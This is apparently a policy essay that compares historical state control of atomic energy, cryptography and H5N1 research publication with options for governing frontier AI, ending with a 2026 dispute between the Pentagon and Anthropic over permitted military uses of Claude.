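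Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act in August 1954. Companies could now own and operate reactors under licence, but they could not own the fuel. The commission and most of industry had wanted to allow private ownership of fuel too, but the Joint Committee doubted that Congress would ever let private firms own enough material for a bomb. Holders of certain patents had to license them to competitors for five years, so that the government's old contractors could not take over the industry. The act kept the category of restricted data, with separate sections on receiving it, disclosing it and tampering with it. It also left the commission with the conflicting jobs of promoting nuclear power and writing the safety rules for it.

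### How far the comparison with AI holds

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that the comparison can help even if the two technologies are not very similar, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. She also notes that the early atomic years made radical proposals respectable for a time. This is a fair defence of the analogy as a way of thinking. Copying the arrangement itself, as in calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, requires a closer likeness, because the state monopoly of 1946 depended on conditions that AI mostly lacks.

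Atomic energy and AI differ in who paid for them. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, and no company would have paid for it. When Congress nationalized the field in 1946, the government already owned nearly everything in it, so there were few private owners to compensate and none with much power to resist. Private investors have paid for most frontier AI, and a state that wanted to own it would have to buy or seize working businesses. High costs do support the analogy in one respect, because they keep the number of leading developers small enough for officials to know whom to watch.

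The analogy is strongest for materials. Nobody can build an atomic bomb without fissile material, however much physics they know. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that advanced chips play the same role in AI, because computing power largely determines what a model can do, and that governments should treat them like enriched uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) agrees that chips, like nuclear material, are expensive, countable and come from a concentrated supply chain. But it cautions that border guards cannot detect chips with a radiation monitor, because chips are not radioactive, and that stolen or published weights are easy to copy and spread. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) also stresses this second difference. Control of chips could therefore slow the training of a new model, but it would do much less to contain a model that had already leaked.

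Commercial demand is a sharper difference between the cases. The commission told Truman in 1949 that the hydrogen bomb had no apparent peacetime use, and useful atomic electricity was years away. The state monopoly deprived the public of very little in its early years, yet it lasted only eight years. AI had millions of paying users before any government tried to take charge of it. Supporters of the analogy would do better to start from the 1954 arrangement, in which private firms ran the reactors, the state kept ownership of the fuel, and weapons data stayed secret. Under a similar scheme for AI, companies would stay in business but need a license to use large numbers of chips.

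Knowledge was also easier to contain in 1946, because nearly every American who knew how to make a bomb had worked for the Manhattan Project. It leaked even so, and Hatz cites work by the philosopher Toby Ord on how Soviet spies defeated the project's security. By 1949 the commission assumed that Soviet scientists understood the ideas behind the hydrogen bomb. Knowledge of how to build AI is spread across company staff, published papers and several countries, so a rule like restricted data would have to make secret what thousands of outsiders already know. The contractor system is a more promising precedent. It gave the government expertise that its own staff lacked, and something like it could work with willing AI companies.

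Nuclear tests can also be detected from a distance. An American monitoring system that Strauss had championed detected the first Soviet test in 1949. Large AI projects are partly visible too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares AI training to uranium enrichment and gives the example of a 960-megawatt data centre campus beside a nuclear power plant, a site that inspectors could find and monitor. But a building's size and power use show only roughly how much computing happens inside. They do not show what a model trained there can do, and no instrument outside the building would detect when the model gained a dangerous ability.

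## Cryptography from 1975 to 2000, when the state lost control

Unlike the state's monopoly on atomic energy, which Congress created by law, the National Security Agency's hold on cryptography, the science of codes, had no statutory basis. It lasted because hardly anyone outside government worked on the subject. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes both cryptography policy and knowledge of the field as largely the NSA's until the 1970s.

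The dispute was over who could publish research on codes, how strong commercial products could be, and who could sell them abroad. In 1975 the NSA made or strongly influenced all three decisions, and the State Department issued the export licences. By 2000 researchers and companies made most of these decisions, and the Commerce Department licensed what remained under control. The NSA took a traditional view of national security, wanting to keep reading foreign messages and to keep American ones secret. Its critics replied that banks and businesses needed good codes too, and that the country would be less safe without them.

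### A standard with a 56-bit key

In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited companies to submit an encryption algorithm for the government's unclassified data. Such an algorithm scrambles a message using a key, a string of binary digits (bits). NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* explains that the bureau meant to publish the algorithm, so security had to depend entirely on keeping the key secret. An eavesdropper can always try every key in turn, but each extra bit doubles the number of keys.

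The bureau asked the NSA to evaluate the entries. The best came from IBM, which had developed an earlier version to protect a British bank's cash dispensers. According to the NSA's declassified internal history, its staff disagreed about whether to help. A good public standard might spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the agency had recently learned that the Soviet Union was intercepting American officials' and defence contractors' telephone calls on a large scale, and it decided that protecting American communications mattered more.

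The NSA then tried to limit the damage to its own work by asking IBM to shorten its design's key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56 bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys. That is 256 times as many as the NSA wanted and one 256th as many as IBM's original design allowed.

Outside scientists suspected that the NSA had also hidden a "trap door" in the algorithm. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) rejected that charge but confirmed that the agency had convinced IBM a shorter key was enough. Later evidence supports both findings and shows that the agency helped strengthen the algorithm. Around 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful new method of attack and found that the standard resisted it unusually well. An IBM designer then revealed that his team had known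 of the method in 1974 and had kept it quiet at the NSA's request.

The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, said in 1979 that the charge of weakening the standard was "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in Stanford's alumni magazine, calls his statements misleading, if not incorrect. That seems fair about the key. An NSA official quoted in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) said the evaluators had not expected the standard to last as long as it did, so nobody had provided for a longer key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

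### The letter of July 1977

Until 1976, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. That year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a scheme in which each person has two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private, so strangers can write to each other securely. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical version, now called RSA. It relies on the fact that a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers but cannot easily recover them from the product.

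Government cryptographers had discovered the RSA technique about five years earlier and still treated it as secret. The NSA had seen Rivest's application for the public grant that supported the work, but it was worded so generally that, according to the NSA's history, the reviewers "did not spot the threat".

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that papers on cryptography might break the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. These required a State Department license to export munitions, which included encryption devices, or technical data about them. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* soon discovered that he worked for the NSA.

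The Senate committee and the NSA's history both concluded that Meyer had acted on his own. The history also shows, however, that the agency was already considering the arms rules as one way to stop publication. Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer for advice, arguing in his memo that poor commercial cryptography was itself "an internal national security threat". The lawyer thought publication was legal and promised that Stanford would defend him. But Hellman recalled the lawyer saying that if Hellman lost, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you". Hellman presented his students' papers for them, and the government did nothing.

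In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel privately advised the President's science adviser that the arms rules were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get a licence before publishing ideas about cryptography. Such a requirement is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. The office added that a narrower review, with precise guidelines and procedural safeguards, might be lawful. The department never published the opinion, but a House subcommittee did in 1980, and Inman told its members that he disagreed with it.

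### Secrecy orders on private inventions

The NSA had firmer legal ground when an inventor applied for a patent. Congress had allowed the Patent Office to keep inventions secret in both world wars, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the power permanent. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) describes how it worked:

1. Patent Office staff compare every application with lists of sensitive subjects that defence agencies supply. In fiscal 1979 they screened 107,409 applications and showed 4,829 to the agencies.
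2. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must issue a secrecy order. It issued 243 that year, 200 of them on applications that already carried classification markings.
3. The inventor gets no patent and may not discuss the invention. In 1980 the penalty for wilful disclosure was up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.
4. The order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it indefinitely. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation.

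The committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders. No court had reviewed whether an order was justified.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order in April 1978 for an encryption device he had developed partly with a public research grant. He was supposed to name everyone who had seen his technical report, but his department might already have sent it to anyone who had asked. At about the same time, Carl Nicolai and two fellow inventors received a secrecy order for a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Nicolai accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy.

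Both inventors went public, and the government withdrew the orders in June and October. Inman blamed a mid-level employee for the Davida order and said his staff had been split over Nicolai's device. He then required a board of senior staff to approve any new request. He observed that Davida would have faced no order if he had published in a journal instead of seeking a patent. The act applied only to people who wanted a patent, which made it seriously weak as a means of control.

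The act is still in force, though the NSA now makes little use of it. Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* reports 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024 and 356 new ones that year, two of them at the NSA's request. Nestor (2026) argues in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that orders on private inventors may be unconstitutional prior restraints, but that inventors have great difficulty getting a court to hear the argument. The last readable list of sensitive subjects, from 1971, included inflatable boats, and the current list is classified, so inventors also get little warning.

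### Voluntary review of research papers

Inman first sought a new law, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, to control cryptography research. According to the NSA's history, his proposal was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom. The House committee found no law that gave the NSA authority over research outside the agency, and no evidence that ideas about codes were automatically secret from the moment they were created, as atomic data were.

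At Inman's request, the American Council on Education formed the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by their professional societies, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that the group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because members had neither sought nor received access to classified information and so could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

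In 1981 the group proposed a voluntary system instead. Authors would send papers to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser, and could still publish regardless of its advice. The NSA would have no veto, and authors could decline to submit their papers to it at all. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge useful in real code systems.

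By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, both of which it resolved with the authors. Pierce nevertheless declared the system a failure in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (1984), citing a journalist's judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. That judgement is hard to reconcile with 46 submissions in a field that, by Wallerstein's estimate, published fewer than 100 papers a year. But the count leaves out any papers that the unwilling half of the field kept back, and the NSA itself worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

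Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the system lasted about a decade before it "fell apart", in Inman's words, as uses for cryptography multiplied. It had suited a field of a few dozen people, most of whom knew each other, and an agency that understood their work. Wallerstein warned that other sciences lacked these features. Frontier AI has at least one of them, since only a few companies build the leading models.

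### The disputes of the 1990s

The next disputes were about software rather than papers. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Someone posted it on the internet that June, and it soon spread abroad. Zimmermann denied posting it himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), though his lawyer said he had given it to friends as a political statement.

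Federal prosecutors in California investigated whether this amounted to exporting a munition without a licence. In September 1993 a grand jury demanded records from two companies, one that sold a version of the program and one that planned to, as *Federal Inquiry on Software Examines Privacy Programs* reported. By then, people around the world were using PGP on thousands of computers. The prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason. According to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*, one of them, William Keane, told reporters that the law had not changed and that anyone planning to put encryption online had "better check with the State Department first".

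In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret algorithm designed by the NSA. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it. During a call the chip also sent a short block of data that identified it. Police with a warrant could use this data to request both halves of the key and decrypt the call.

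The administration had a reasonable case. Its algorithm was much stronger than the 1977 standard, nobody had to use it, and without a scheme like it, strong encryption would eventually defeat lawful wiretaps. Opponents objected that the stored keys would attract thieves, that outsiders could not inspect a secret algorithm, and that no foreign customer would buy a telephone if the U.S. government held the key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could forge the identifying block, so that the chip encrypted as usual but investigators could not recover the key. Few people outside the government bought Clipper telephones, and the administration gave up on the chip within a few years.

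By this time the NSA's view was one of several. A report on encryption policy by a panel of the ACM (1994), a society of computer scientists, gave a chapter each to law enforcement, national security and privacy.

In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, but in 1992 the State Department had told him that he needed an arms licence. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. That December she held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they set no firm deadline for officials to decide and did not allow for prompt review by a judge, much as Pierce had argued twelve years earlier.

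President Clinton had already moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, by an executive order of November 1996. The transfer changed which department decided on licences, but did not make exporting much easier. The Defense and Justice departments could still object to a licence. For two years, companies could export products with 56-bit keys fairly easily if they promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover keys. Bernstein extended his suit to the new rules, and Patel ruled against those too in 1997.

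A federal appeals court upheld the judge's ruling for Bernstein by two votes to one in May 1999. That autumn it withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. In January 2000 the Commerce Department issued new rules that let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers in most countries after a single technical review. Programmers could post freely available source code online if they notified the department. Bernstein's case ended without a final ruling on whether the licensing system was constitutional. The clearest appeals court decision still standing is *Junger v. Daley*, from April 2000, in which another court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

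### Why the state lost, and what carries over to AI

The courts mattered less than the fame of the Bernstein case suggests. Judge Patel ruled against the government three times, but it kept requiring export licenses while it appealed. The prospect of a final defeat probably explains why the 2000 rules were so generous to people who published source code, but not why the administration also relaxed controls on commercial products. The case would be of limited help to AI companies. The appeals judges stressed that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and nobody can read a model's weights in that way. A company that keeps its model on its own servers also isn't trying to publish it. It could still argue that the model's answers are speech, or that officials had treated it unfairly.

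Commercial demand explains the timing best. In fiscal 1978 American exports of encryption devices were worth $800,000, and few businesses cared about the rules. Inman recalled that the only early buyers besides governments were drug dealers. By the late 1990s online shops and banks needed encryption, software firms were losing foreign sales, and more than half the members of the House of Representatives had signed on to a bill to relax the controls. Demand for AI is already far larger, but it may not produce the same resistance. Buyers of encryption wanted a product that no government could open, whereas a bank that rents an AI model loses little if a security agency has tested it first.

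Foreign supply made the export limits look increasingly pointless. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government knew about this competition well before it relaxed the limits. In a 1996 order, Clinton declared that exporting American encryption products could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed. A competent mathematician anywhere could write a good encryption program, but building a frontier AI model takes a large data centre and thousands of advanced chips, so fewer countries can supply a substitute for American models. Chinese companies, however, already let anyone download capable models.

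Cryptography and hosted AI models differ most in how easily people can copy them. Nobody could recall PGP once it was on the internet. The export rules didn't cover books, so in 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which readers abroad could legally buy and type or scan into a computer. By contrast, a company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off every user within hours, and officials can order it to do so, as the export dispute over Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. They lose this control if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. A government that wants to control AI has a much better chance with hosted models than the NSA had with encryption, as long as users can't get a published model that is nearly as good.

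### The influence the NSA kept

The NSA lost less intelligence than it had feared. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign users adopted strong encryption much more slowly than the agency had expected, and Hellman added that those who adopted it often made mistakes that left their messages readable.

The agency also kept some influence over research. From 1977 the National Science Foundation, which funds university science, sent the NSA grant proposals on cryptography for comment, because the foundation knew of no comparable expertise elsewhere in the government. The NSA helps test AI models today for a similar reason. In 1980 it warned that publishing new work by Adleman and Rivest could harm national security, and offered to discuss funding the work. Adleman feared that his work would end up classified. The foundation funded it instead, but required him to report results that might be classifiable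 and withhold them for up to sixty days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest and negotiated milder ones. The NSA began its own programme of unclassified grants in 1982.

The NSA's influence on technical standards lasted longest. In 1987 Congress made the National Bureau of Standards (later renamed NIST), not the NSA, responsible for securing the government's unclassified civilian computers, but the bureau still relied on the NSA's advice. In 2006 NIST approved an NSA-designed method for generating the random numbers from which computers make keys. The next year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain constants in the method could have kept secret information that would let them predict its output. NIST did not advise against using the method until 2013, after newspapers reported on leaked NSA documents that revived suspicion that the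 agency had done this.

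## Bird flu research in 2011 and 2012, when scientists were asked not to publish

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his group had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Virologists use ferrets as stand-ins for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had a similar result. By January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases of H5N1, 340 of them fatal, though some scientists thought the true death rate was much lower because nobody counted mild infections. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, but the two studies suggested that it might evolve to do so.

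Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. Authors and editors normally decide what to print, but American officials advised them to omit parts of these papers, and Dutch officials claimed a veto. The American review was voluntary, like the NSA's review of cryptography papers thirty years earlier. The security concern at first was that terrorists might use a published method to start a pandemic. Over the following years officials worried more about laboratory accidents, and the US government shifted its attention from publication to whether to fund such research at all.

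### The board's first answer

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the US government on legitimate biological research that others could misuse. It has up to 25 voting members, with backgrounds from microbiology to law enforcement, and 15 federal departments and agencies send non-voting members. The board had no legal authority to stop a paper or require changes to it (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In 2007 it had proposed a system for spotting risky research early. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the proposal had still received no official response when the bird flu papers arrived.

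Accounts differ on whose concerns led to the review. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* credits the journals' editors. In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge, traces the review to the White House National Security Staff, who saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services, which asked the board for advice. Both accounts may be true. If Ehrlich is right, the national security establishment, even narrowly defined, started the review but left the judgement to a board made up largely of scientists.

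In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, because it judged that the possible harm exceeded the benefits. It wanted the journals to print the general conclusions, because health officials needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but to omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The National Institutes of Health, the health department's research agency, had funded both studies. According to its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the department gave the board's advice to the authors and editors as "non-binding recommendations", and the government was working on a secure way to give the omitted details to people with a legitimate need for them.

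In January Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. They later extended it, and it lasted a year.

### The reversal, and why limited sharing failed

The authors presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting on the studies in February 2012, and afterwards revised their papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March, questioned both authors and received a classified briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

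The board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) shows that the two sides disagreed about what Fouchier had made. The majority did not think his paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals, so they saw little prospect of anyone misusing it soon. The six dissenters thought it did describe such a virus, but they were less worried by Kawaoka's paper because his group had worked with less virulent strains.

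They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority had seen new evidence from the field that knowing about particular mutations could help officials monitor the virus in animals and choose vaccines. The dissenters replied that natural viruses might evolve differently and that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. They added that attention to the laboratory mutations might even distract people from more important ones.

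The December advice had depended on controlled access, a middle option between open publication and secrecy, and by March nobody had a workable version of it. The board said it raised complex questions, many of them legal. The system would have had to reach health officials in the countries where H5N1 was endemic, and every new recipient would have been another possible source of a leak. Members of the majority also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information, which could damage cooperation on the next outbreak. Without a way to share the details selectively, redaction would have withheld them from the people who were supposed to benefit. The dissenters agreed that such a system was badly needed, but still voted against publishing Fouchier's paper.

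The revised papers, the new data and the failure of limited sharing all came before the board at once, so it is hard to say which changed the most votes. In April the NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced that he and the health secretary accepted the board's advice. Collins (2012) noted in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the Dutch government was still conducting its own review of Fouchier's work.

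### The Dutch export licence

Some Dutch officials wanted to block Fouchier's paper outright but had no law made for the purpose, so they turned to the European Union's export controls on dual-use goods, which also cover technical information. On 7 March the health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that anyone sending detailed information about the virus outside the EU needed a permit, as CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported. That would include sending the paper to *Science*, an American journal.

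The EU rules exempt fundamental research, and Fouchier said his work qualified. At other times he had described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines, which sounds more applied. "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript," he said in April, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He risked up to six years in prison if he published without one. He applied under protest later that month, and the government granted the licence. Both papers appeared in mid-2012.

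Erasmus then sued to overturn the principle. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government, citing international obligations to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. The judges said that Erasmus had nothing to complain about because it had received its licence, so the lower court should not have taken the case.

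The appeals court did not decide whether the research was fundamental or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) is largely an interview with Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity for the Dutch academy of sciences. He said most people assumed that the requirement was still in force, and that a scientist who objected to it would have to go to court before applying for a licence. A paper in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, though readers abroad might have it within minutes.

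The government considered itself vindicated. Its veto had barely delayed the paper, but it had made a defiant scientist apply for permission, which the American board could not have done. In October 2014 the government rejected the academy's proposal for a permanent commission to advise scientists on such cases, saying its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

### From advice on papers to conditions on grants

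The American board had complained that it was reviewing the risks far too late, after the experiments were finished and the papers written. On the first day of the board's March meeting, the government issued a policy for reviewing federally funded research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. Officials would look for risks when considering a grant and during the research, and could refuse funding. The policy would have covered both bird flu studies had it existed when the scientists proposed them.

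In February 2013 the health department added a stricter procedure for H5N1. A proposal to make the virus spread through the air between mammals had to meet seven criteria and pass a review above the level of the agency that wanted to fund it. The agency could not fund a proposal that the department rejected. Epstein thinks the most important criterion was that the new virus could also arise in nature. Otherwise, the experiment would protect people only against a danger it had created.

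Laboratory accidents led to the next change in policy. In 2014 leading federal laboratories admitted that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. That October the White House paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more dangerous in mammals, until it had a new policy. Agencies could make exceptions for work "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". One group of scientists wanted a proper risk assessment before anyone created more such viruses. Another, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that the work was safe and essential, and that its benefits were too unpredictable for an accurate assessment.

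The health department ended its part of the pause in December 2017 and introduced a new review procedure. Over the next seven years it reviewed four projects. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third, and rejected the fourth. In a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research of this kind. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the research escaped review, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

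The definition of "gain-of-function" research also became a political problem. The term can mean any experiment that gives an organism new or stronger properties, or only the few that might cause a pandemic. After COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, critics asked whether NIH-funded work on coronaviruses at a laboratory there should have gone to review. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the agency's infectious disease institute, denied it. Epstein observes that they were using different definitions. The origin of the pandemic remains disputed.

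Congress first legislated on the subject in December 2022, when it told the White House science office to set a single policy for federally funded work. The office issued one in May 2024, but on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to replace it. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), warned that dangerous gain-of-function research could cause widespread death and weaken "economic and national security". It suspended federal funding for work that might qualify as such research. The science office had 120 days to write a new policy, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes, but it took more than fourteen months.

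### The policy of July 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced review with a ban for the most dangerous work. No federal agency may fund research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as making it easier to transmit, if the result could seriously harm society. That harm includes damage to the economy, trade and the environment, even without a pandemic, and the policy mentions tourism, hunting and fishing.

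If it is unclear whether a project meets the definition, it goes to a single new review body, which can draw on information from intelligence and defence agencies. Agencies had 90 days to set up the body and 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue guidance. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to create their own review committees. A scientist whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violations can cut off an institution's federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

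Scientists have complained mainly about the wording. Under a footnote, reviewers should weigh medical benefits against potential harm, which is hard to reconcile with a flat prohibition. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, said that the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University called it an attempt to chill all research on infectious disease. Forty projects suspended in 2025 were still suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

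The policy has done much less to change how papers are published. It says journal editors "could consider" stricter review of risky papers. Funding agencies can attach conditions about sensitive information to a grant, but an American journal that receives a worrying paper from a privately funded laboratory is in nearly the same position as *Science* was in 2011.

### Advice, public money and AI

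The board's advice had influence without legal force. Two journals held back papers they could have printed, and the authors rewrote them. But the board changed its December advice before the editors had to choose between following it and publishing in full, so the case does not show whether they would have defied the board. The editors and authors also had reasons to cooperate that had little to do with the board's authority. Flu researchers depended on public grants, and a journal that published instructions for making a pandemic virus would have faced serious criticism. An AI developer also has a reputation to protect, but it may lose a large amount of revenue, and its lead over competitors, if it waits several months for advisers to decide.

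Ehrlich proposed a presidential commission with its own staff and budget that would set its own agenda. She wanted to limit the role of any agency that had funded the research under discussion, since it would naturally favour publishing work it had thought worth funding. The new review body has a stronger position than the old board because it gives its advice before research is funded. It still only makes recommendations, and the funding agencies that set it up make the final decision. An AI review office would face a similar conflict of interest if it belonged to a department eager to use the models.

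Public funding gave officials a form of control that they mostly lack over frontier AI. They needed no new law to refuse a grant, because refusing one does not ban the research. But this control does not reach anyone who does not want the money. Epstein stresses that the executive cannot restrict privately funded research without authority from Congress, and the 2026 policy leaves that problem to a working group. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* finds the same gap in the rules on buying synthetic DNA. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so control through public funding would miss most of the field.

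The policy extends the government's influence beyond the projects it funds. An institution that takes any federal life sciences money must also look for dangerous work it does with other funding and report it each year. Officials could write similar terms into contracts with AI companies. But a company with enough commercial customers can turn down a contract, while a university hospital can hardly give up federal research grants.

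AI differs most from the bird flu case in how it allows limited sharing. The board could not find a way to let health officials use the results without giving them the method. An AI developer can let selected people use a hosted model without giving them the weights. As long as the weights stay secure, officials reviewing a model have a practical alternative to full release or secrecy.

The 2026 policy places few restrictions on AI. Its ban does not cover purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless the research involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The restrictions begin when a scientist proposes to make the agent in a laboratory. The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in the computational stage.

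## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

In February 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms that the Pentagon had demanded for the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Until then the Pentagon had accepted the limits in the company's terms of use. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use. When Anthropic kept two restrictions, he declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, under laws about sabotage and spying in information technology. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether he had the authority to do so.

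### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of what followed, based on mostly undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon eventually permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or enforce the limits by technical means.

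At first, the department did not seem troubled by the restrictions. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

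The argument soon became public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and weapons in democracies. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, later described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop other agencies and the department's partners from working with it. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense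 Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

In a public reply on 26 February, Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

### The actions of 27 February and 3 March

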